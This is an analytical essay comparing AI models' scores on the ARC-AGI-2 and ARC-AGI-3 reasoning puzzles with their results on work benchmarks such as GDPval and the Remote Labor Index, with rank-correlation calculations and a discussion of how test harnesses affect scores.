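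A statistical model with several skills can predict answers better than a model with one, even when the skills are very highly correlated. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available language models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their statistical model had one skill for science and mathematics questions and another for the remaining subjects. The two skills had a correlation of 0.965, yet this model predicted unseen answers better than a model with one skill.

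Even that small difference changed which models ranked highest. Choosing the top 50 models by overall MMLU score for a job that required technical reasoning would miss about 22% of the top 50 on the science and mathematics questions. The skills behind ARC-AGI and the Remote Labor Index could therefore be closely related across all models and still rank the leading ones differently.

Zhu found a similar pattern for tests of paid and multi-step work. Once Zhu adjusted for release date, the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But three factors predicted a model's score on a work benchmark slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu's 12 benchmarks did not include ARC-AGI, the Remote Labor Index or GBAEval, so the result does not contradict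 the lab's. But it suggests that work benchmarks in general are less distinct from other tests than the name "Agentic Capabilities" implies.

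## Models of the same period ranked on puzzles and on paid work

The four-skill model does not estimate how strongly puzzle skill and practical skill are correlated among current models. Comparing models released within a few months of one another is more direct, because age then contributes little to the correlation. The correlations below range from moderately negative to strongly positive, and no set contains enough models to settle the question. But several models near the top of ARC-AGI-2 have done clearly worse at paid work than models with lower puzzle scores.

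### Grok 4 and the first GDPval results

xAI's Grok 4 led commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in July 2025. Wizwand's *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)* lists it at 16.0%, nearly twice Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. Although the page's title refers to the public evaluation, its Claude and o3 figures match ARC Prize's semi-private results.

That autumn, OpenAI published its first GDPval results for seven AI models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* adds that GPT-5 came second and GPT-4o last, with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between them.

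The table adds automation rates on the Remote Labor Index from Hills's *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*. Labels such as "high" are reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. As before, a dash marks a figure the comparison does not use.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
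| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.6% (Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens) | 47.6% | – |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| o3 (high) | 6.5% | 35.2% | – |
| o4-mini (high on ARC-AGI-2) | 6.1% | 29.1% | – |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | between 12.5% and 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | between 12.5% and 39.0% | 0.8% |

If Opus 4 stands in for its close successor, Opus 4.1, four models have results on both ARC-AGI-2 and GDPval. Three of them rank in the same order on both tests. The fourth, Grok 4, is first on ARC-AGI-2, so the rank correlation (ρ) across all four depends on where it places on GDPval. Second place would give Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Third place would give a ρ of 0.4, and fourth −0.2.

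The graders' reasons for preferring the human's work suggest why Grok 4 led on puzzles but not on paid work. Grok 4 and GPT-5 made the fewest accuracy errors of the four models whose failures Patwardhan and colleagues analysed. But Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference material or used the wrong format. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test for these failures, because every answer is a single grid.

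Claude's win was partly due to the product rather than the model. The researchers ran it through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, and it did especially well on layout and formatting. The comparison also wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

On the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 tied for second place with Claude Sonnet 4.5, behind an agent called Manus. Of the index's 240 projects, Manus completed only six to the required standard, Grok 4 five, GPT-5 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Differences of one or two projects are too small to rank the models reliably.

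### Late 2025 and spring 2026

At the end of 2025, three leading models ranked in the same order on ARC-AGI-2 and on two measures of work. Overchat AI, a chatbot vendor, reports ARC-AGI-2 scores of 52.9% for GPT-5.2 and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro must have scored lower, because ARC Prize named Opus 4.5 the best verified commercial model in a post written after Gemini 3 Pro's release and copied on Longterm Wiki.

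Fortune reported GDPval scores of 70.9%, 59.6% and 53.3%, in the same order. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 55.6%, 52.0% and 43.3%. Both benchmarks have a rank correlation of 1 with ARC-AGI, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so each match would occur by chance one time in six. On the older SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2, 80.9% to 80.0%.

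For 2026 models, the most complete GDPval results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In its version, GDPval-AA, models do the GDPval tasks with a command line and web access. Another AI model, instead of a professional, then picks the better of two responses. Artificial Analysis converts these results into Elo ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

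The next table covers eight models from February to June 2026. The ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the directory There's An AI For That. Those for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 come from AI Stats' page *ARC-AGI-2*. The Opus 4.8 score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Fable 5 score comes from ARC Prize's results list.

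The SWE-bench score for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic. The others come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that compiled them from several leaderboards. The Remote Labor Index rates are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brackets show the effort setting where the source gives one.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GDPval-AA, March | SWE-bench Verified | Remote Labor Index |
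|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 69.2% (high) | 1606 (max) | 81.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 60.4% | 1633 (max) | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 77.1% | below 1606 | 80.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 73.3% | 1667 (xhigh) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 75.8% | – | 87.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 85.0% | – | 82.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by early June | 72.1% (high) | – | 88.6% | 8.3% |
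| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 89.2% | – | 95.0% | 15.8% |

The first four models had all come out within a month. On ARC-AGI-2 their order was Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6. On GDPval-AA it was GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not among the top three in mid-March. The rank differences are 3 for Gemini, 1 for GPT-5.4, 0 for Opus and 2 for Sonnet. Their squares add up to 14, so

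ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.4

Like Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best puzzle score in its group and a poor result on office work. It also had the lowest SWE-bench Verified score of the six models that have one. Across those six, the squared rank differences add up to 24, so ρ is 1 − 144/210 = 0.31.

The ranking on the Remote Labor Index is closer to the puzzle ranking. Of its four models, only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. But release date correlates perfectly with the index ranking, because each model completed more projects than the one before it. Test conditions also changed, since Opus 4.6 ran in older software, while the later three had stronger tools and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the default of $50.

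Two comparisons in the table are more informative than the overall correlations. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 13 points on ARC-AGI-2 but lost to it on SWE-bench Verified, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 at 1769 and Opus 4.8 at 1890 in June. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the ARC-AGI-2 score fell by almost four points, while the GDPval-AA rating rose from 1753 in April to 1890. Opus 4.8 might have done better on the puzzles at its maximum setting, but that run failed because of timeouts and ARC Prize excluded it.

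A year after Grok 4, its successor Grok 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. ARC Prize lists it at 52.6% on ARC-AGI-2, far below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Yet in Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026), it passed 29% of about 2,000 professional tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Opus 4.8. Snorkel, a data company, wrote the tasks with experts and had another AI model grade the answers, passing only perfect ones. One company's private test is limited evidence, but the result makes it less likely that Grok 4's record reflects a lasting weakness of xAI's models at office work.

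### The newest models

For September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement includes results on two more tests of practical work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of difficult command-line tasks, and AutomationBench tests models on tasks in business software. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. It lists no ARC-AGI-2 score for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the table uses ARC Prize's score for that model at high effort.

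| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 37.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 52.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 44.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 19.1% | – |

For the five models with AutomationBench scores, the rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and AutomationBench is 0.6 (Σd² = 8). For the same models, the correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench is 0.3 (Σd² = 14). Both values fall between the same models' correlations on two coding tests, which are 0.8 for DeepSWE and −0.5 for FrontierCode.

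Adding Gemini 3.8 Flash changes the correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and each of the three other benchmarks on which it has a score. It ties for last on ARC-AGI-2 but comes second on DeepSWE with 73.8%, which lowers that correlation from 0.8 to 0.41. It comes last on FrontierCode with 43.6%, which raises that correlation from −0.5 to 0. It also comes last on Terminal-Bench, which raises that correlation from 0.3 to 0.55.

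The most recent set uses Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from late November. Its ratings cannot be compared with those from the spring, because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September. Six models released since the start of September are among the benchmark's 15 highest entries and also have an ARC-AGI-2 score from ARC Prize. The effort settings for ARC-AGI-2 come from LLM Reference's page *ARC-AGI-2*. The ranks are in brackets.

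| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% (1) | 1733, high (6) | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8%, xhigh (2) | 1830, max (3) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3%, high (3) | 1866, max (1) | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0%, max (4) | 1767, max (4) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% (5) | 1838, max (2) | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% (6) | 1746, max (5) | 1 |

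The squared differences add up to 40, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 40) ÷ (6 × 35) = −0.14

Gemini 4 Carbon accounts for more than half of the sum. It is rated 133 points below Opus 5.5, so it would lose about 68% of comparisons between the two. That gap is much larger than the margin of error, about 25 points for each model. The correlation among the other five models is 0.5.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, an exception in the other direction, solved about ten percentage points fewer puzzles than Fable 5.2 but did about equally well on GDPval-AA. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis rates Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781, the reverse of their order on ARC-AGI-2.

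Using only the 15 highest entries leaves out models that are weak at office work, such as DeepSeek's September version of V4.1 Flash. That model scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Artificial Analysis fixes its rating at 1600 as the anchor of the scale. It would rank last on both tests, and adding it would raise the correlation to 0.29. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, but no OpenAI model is among the 15 entries. If Artificial Analysis had rated GPT-6.2 by then, its rating was below 1730, and adding only GPT-6.2 to the original six would lower the correlation to −0.46.

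### How often chance would produce these correlations

If ARC-AGI-2 scores were unrelated to performance on a work test, all 24 possible orders of the four models on that test would be equally likely. One order matches the puzzle order exactly. Three others differ only by a swap of two neighbours, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the puzzle order. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or higher in four cases out of 24.

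The table below gives the same count for the other comparisons. Its last column shows how many orders have a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one and in the same direction.

| Comparison with ARC-AGI-2 | Models | Correlation | Orders at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, March 2026 | 4 | −0.4 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Remote Labor Index, February to June 2026 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 of 24 (17%) |
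| SWE-bench Verified, February to June 2026 | 6 | 0.31 | 203 of 720 (28%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September 2026 | 5 | 0.3 | 41 of 120 (34%) |
| AutomationBench, September 2026 | 5 | 0.6 | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, November 2026 | 6 | −0.14 | 289 of 720 (40%) |

None of these correlations would be surprising if puzzle scores were unrelated to performance at work. With four models, only perfect agreement would meet the usual 5% standard, and with six models the correlation would have to be at least 0.83. The six comparisons also share models, so they are not independent evidence.

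They don't show that the relationship is absent either. An approximate 95% interval for the November figure runs from about −0.9 to 0.8, which rules out little except near-perfect agreement or disagreement. If the true correlation among models of the same age were 0.5, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. ARC Prize has published 38 ARC-AGI-2 results since June, so such a study is feasible. It would also have to compare models of similar size and cost.

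### Small gaps, effort settings and missing scores

The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains 120 puzzles, so each puzzle is worth 0.8 percentage points. Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which are at the top of the ranking, score within about one puzzle of one another, so a second run could easily change their order.

A single model's results on individual puzzles can differ between effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists which of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles the model solved at high and at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the model solved several puzzles it had failed at high effort, but failed some it had solved.

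More effort usually raises scores, but not always. On the semi-private puzzles, Fable 5.2 scored 86.7% at low effort, 93.8% at xhigh (the second-highest setting) and 92.5% at max. The November table uses its xhigh score for the puzzles and its max rating for office work. The correlation would be −0.03 if both came from max, and −0.26 if both came from xhigh, where its GDPval-AA rating is only 1753.

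Effort settings can matter even more on work tests. In June, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 at 1769 on xhigh and 1443 on low, which means the higher setting would win about 87% of comparisons. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's best score across settings, as OpenAI does in its announcement. This shows the upper limit of what a model can do, but the puzzle score and the work score may come from settings with very different prices and speeds.

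Developers also choose which results to publish. Most of the spring ARC-AGI-2 scores on There's An AI For That are labeled "self-reported", although some match ARC Prize's own figures. If a company with excellent puzzle scores leaves out a disappointing work score, the remaining models will show a higher correlation than the full set would. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with GDPval, where a competitor's model scored highest.

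Published figures can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Fortune compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found five altered results. In one, Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics test FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78%. None of the altered results that The Next Web describes is an ARC-AGI-2 or coding score, but anyone comparing models from a launch page should record when they copied the numbers.

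### How closely the work tests resemble work

A weak correlation could also mean that the work tests are poor measures of work. To build GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations in those sectors with the highest total earnings. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but the test excludes manual work, tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and anything that requires talking to other people.

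GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can infer an unstated rule from a few examples, an ability that might also help it work out missing context in office work. GDPval largely removes the need to do that, so its correlation with ARC-AGI-2 could understate the value of puzzle skill.

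Judgments of quality are also uncertain. Two human graders agreed on only 71% of GDPval comparisons. Better prompts and software raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, slightly more than its lead over o3. A tie or win is also weak evidence of time saved. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But checking the result took 109 minutes, and a professional had to redo the work when it wasn't good enough. The researchers estimate that a professional who tried GPT-5 once and then fixed any failures would be only 1.12 times as fast as one who worked without it.

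The Remote Labor Index covers 23 kinds of freelance work, and its projects took people over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judge the results. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude, which only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The AI judge still ranked models almost as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.90. If GDPval-AA's judge is similar, its rankings are more reliable than the size of the gaps between models' scores.

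The Center for AI Safety also found a problem with extending METR's time horizon beyond software. The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as the time people needed for a job rose. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

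When AI improves individual tasks, a company's output may rise much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and fit the parts together, so faster coding can leave more work waiting at those stages. A model could have the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 and every coding test without enabling a company to release much more software.

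## GPT-5.6 Sol and later models on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is more like office and software work than ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles are, because a player has to act, watch what happens and keep going for dozens or hundreds of moves. It might therefore better predict how well AI agents do at work. But in its first months, models that companies already paid for scored close to zero. Half a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score. Part of that rise came from changes to the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model, keeps its notes and passes on its moves.

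### How the games work

Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. A key might rotate a shape or move two objects at once. Players discover the controls and the goal by trying things out. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

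Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* uses these people's results to score an agent on each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the middle performer among the people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model doesn't lower its score by reasoning longer between moves. If the human figure is 12 actions and the agent needs 30, the level score is (12 ÷ 30)² = 0.16, or 16%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise wasteful play; without the square, the score would be 40%. It also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. An agent that uses fewer actions than the human figure can score a little over 100% on a level, but not on a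 whole game.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, which makes 15 in total. Suppose an agent matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2, scores the 16% above on level 3 and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.16) ÷ 15 = 0.13

The final score is the average over all games. A typical person would not get 100%, because the human figure excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

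### Useful models with scores near zero

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models it listed, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and a test version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. The semi-private set has 55 games. If each had five levels, an agent could score 0.50% by completing only the first level of about four games as efficiently as people do. Yet Opus 4.6 fixed 81.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours, and programmers were already paying for agents built on similar models.

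Scores this low were also no use for ranking the models. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at repairing software but scored lower, at 0.18%. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, which ARC Prize announced together with a change to the instructions it gives every model.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%. OpenAI found this low score puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. It had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

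No model on the market in early July had reached 10% on ARC-AGI-3, so a company that required that score before buying would have rejected all of them. A low score was not evidence that a model lacked practical ability.

### Knowledge and a way to check answers

ARC Prize thinks reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can check their answers exactly, which would explain this mismatch. Programming meets both conditions, and so does much of mathematics, where a reader or a program can check a proof line by line. In an unfamiliar game, a model has no knowledge of the rules and gets little feedback on its progress until a level ends.

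ARC Prize finds it strange that models, unlike people, apparently can't reason about things they know little about. It expects automation to spread field by field, as companies pay for the necessary data and checks wherever they can earn the money back.

If this is right, an ARC-AGI-3 score should be a poor guide to programming and a better one to jobs that involve unfamiliar tools and have no quick way to check the work. The explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol's record well, but it is hard to test because it would fit almost any later result too. A model that does well on new games may have learned to reason without knowledge of the field, or its developers may have given it that knowledge by training it on similar games. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

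### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The scores alone don't show what the models did wrong. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used coding agents to compare 160 recorded games and reasoning traces with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games.

The most common failure was identifying what a move did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then paint the target pattern.

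Both models also misidentified new games as existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves acting on that mistake.

Winning a level could hurt a model's play on the next one. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

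ARC Prize expects agents at work to fail in the same ways when they meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools. That is plausible, but its analysis includes no data from work. Human graders of paid tasks have mostly recorded other kinds of failure, such as missing files and wrong formats. However, those tasks came with full instructions, so a model had few chances to misunderstand the goal.

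### What the harness threw away

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. In a long game, the model would lose the early moves, which had often shown it what the controls did.

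OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI does not say how much each setting contributed.

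ARC Prize's own harness may therefore have caused some of the behavior it observed in the spring. On one game, GPT-5.5 named the right mechanic, then switched between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as explanations without settling on one. This might well happen if a model lost its reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7's mistakes, because it carried the same wrong theory from one level to the next. The harness also allowed some memory, since it passed the model's whole reply to the next turn and a model could write its plans there. Alongside the Opus 4.8 result, ARC Prize changed its instructions to explicitly invite models to do this.

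Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the official harness later in July, so memory was not the only thing holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. ARC Prize credits the result to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 rewrote games in algebraic notation, came up with equations for reflections by itself and solved five games that no model had solved before.

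OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 comes from the semi-private ones, yet The Decoder presented OpenAI's figure as a win over Opus 5. ARC Prize has described the public games both as easier than the semi-private ones, in *ARC-AGI-3*, and as harder, in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones suggest that the public games are easier, in which case its lead over Opus 5 may not be real.

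### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn models

ARC Prize responded by reporting two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses on 3 September 2026. The table shows these results and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

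| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score when the model has the developer's memory features, but without them it scores 24 points higher at maximum effort than at medium. More reasoning per move seems to make up for some of the lost memory. It also makes the run cheaper, because the model needs fewer moves to finish a game.

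ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described the game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state, much as Opus 5 had begun to do.

In April, Semafor reported that Chollet thought any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra, ARC Prize described a "noticeable step-function change" in the abilities of leading models but did not call Astra AGI.

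Later models show the same gap between harnesses. Faisal reports the figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The other Fable score is from ARC Prize's results list. The list doesn't name the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
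| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 ranks first in one column and third in the other. The Standard scores span 31 points and the Provider Adapter scores span less than three, so only the Standard harness can still separate the leading models.

With the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 55 percentage points in the two months between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The results list is misleading because it makes the rise look like 92 points. Its only ARC-AGI-3 column gives GPT-5.6's score with the Standard harness (7.78%) and GPT-6's score with the Provider Adapter (99.95%).

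### ARC Prize's case for a common harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles tasks it was not prepared for, but a harness can contain a lot of human preparation. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize's human testers started without a briefing, a strategy or outside tools, and it wants models to start the same way.

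Its main evidence is a test with Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. They developed it on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus scored 0% with and without it. A harness that works well on a few games may therefore not help on others, although two games are too few to show how often this happens. The idea behind the harness has also succeeded elsewhere. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, and her co-authors won first place in the paper track of the 2026 competition with an approach that stores a model's full history and lets the model search it with code.

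A more elaborate harness had even larger effects. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a working program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, seven times its official score on the same set. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which inflates both figures. They also used only public games, which anyone designing a harness can study in advance. Even so, a model with an official score below 8% evidently had most of the reasoning ability that the games require.

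Noqta reports that Chollet would forbid harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that are open to all of a developer's customers. That rule would allow OpenAI's two settings but forbid Schema.

### Which score should predict work

Agents used for work normally keep their memory. Codex retains reasoning and applies compaction automatically, so the Provider Adapter score describes the product programmers will use. OpenAI recommends comparing models on tests with these settings, which is in its interest but also makes sense. Customers could learn very little about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in Codex from its Standard score of 7.8%.

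Companies that use AI for important work also build software around the model for their own tasks, as Zeng and colleagues did for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that better harnesses are valuable because they make it possible to automate more tasks, even if they are not progress towards AGI. ARC Prize also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to language models, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

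The Provider Adapter score is therefore, in principle, the better predictor of how well an agent will do at work, but it is little help in choosing among the leading models, which all score above 97%. The Standard score still differs between them. It also measures how well a model writes down what it will need later, a skill that could matter on projects so long that even a good summary loses details, though nobody has shown that it does. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 on the Standard harness and is among the 15 highest entries on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which include no OpenAI model. This fits the idea, but it is only one pair of models, and Artificial Analysis may not have rated GPT-6.2 at the time.

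### Whether work scores rose as well

GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are OpenAI models, so they make a reasonable before-and-after comparison.

Astra's gains varied widely across the tests in OpenAI's launch tables. It gained 1.4 points on the coding test DeepSWE and 5.8 on FrontierCode, but 20.6 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its score on the business-software tasks of AutomationBench more than doubled. On two tests of exploiting security flaws listed by Willison, Astra scored 100% and 42.4%, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

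None of these gains is as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3, where the Standard score went from 7.8% to 62.7%. Some of the difference comes from squaring the efficiency ratio. An agent that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as humans would score 7.8%, and one that needed 1.3 times as many would score about 60%. Real agents also fail levels outright, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the score exaggerates the improvement.

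Still, the gains are larger where ARC-AGI-3 would predict them. Astra improved a lot at operating software step by step but only slightly on the two coding tests, which are closer to the work that ARC Prize says models could already automate. This is the best evidence so far that ARC-AGI-3 measures something useful at work, but it comes from one pair of models, and OpenAI changed much else between them.

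Astra's lead over its competitors was smaller on work tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by only two points. R&D World reports that Astra came third on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability with 61, five points behind Fable 5.1. METR's time horizon doesn't help with the comparison, because METR (2026) warns that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on methodological choices.

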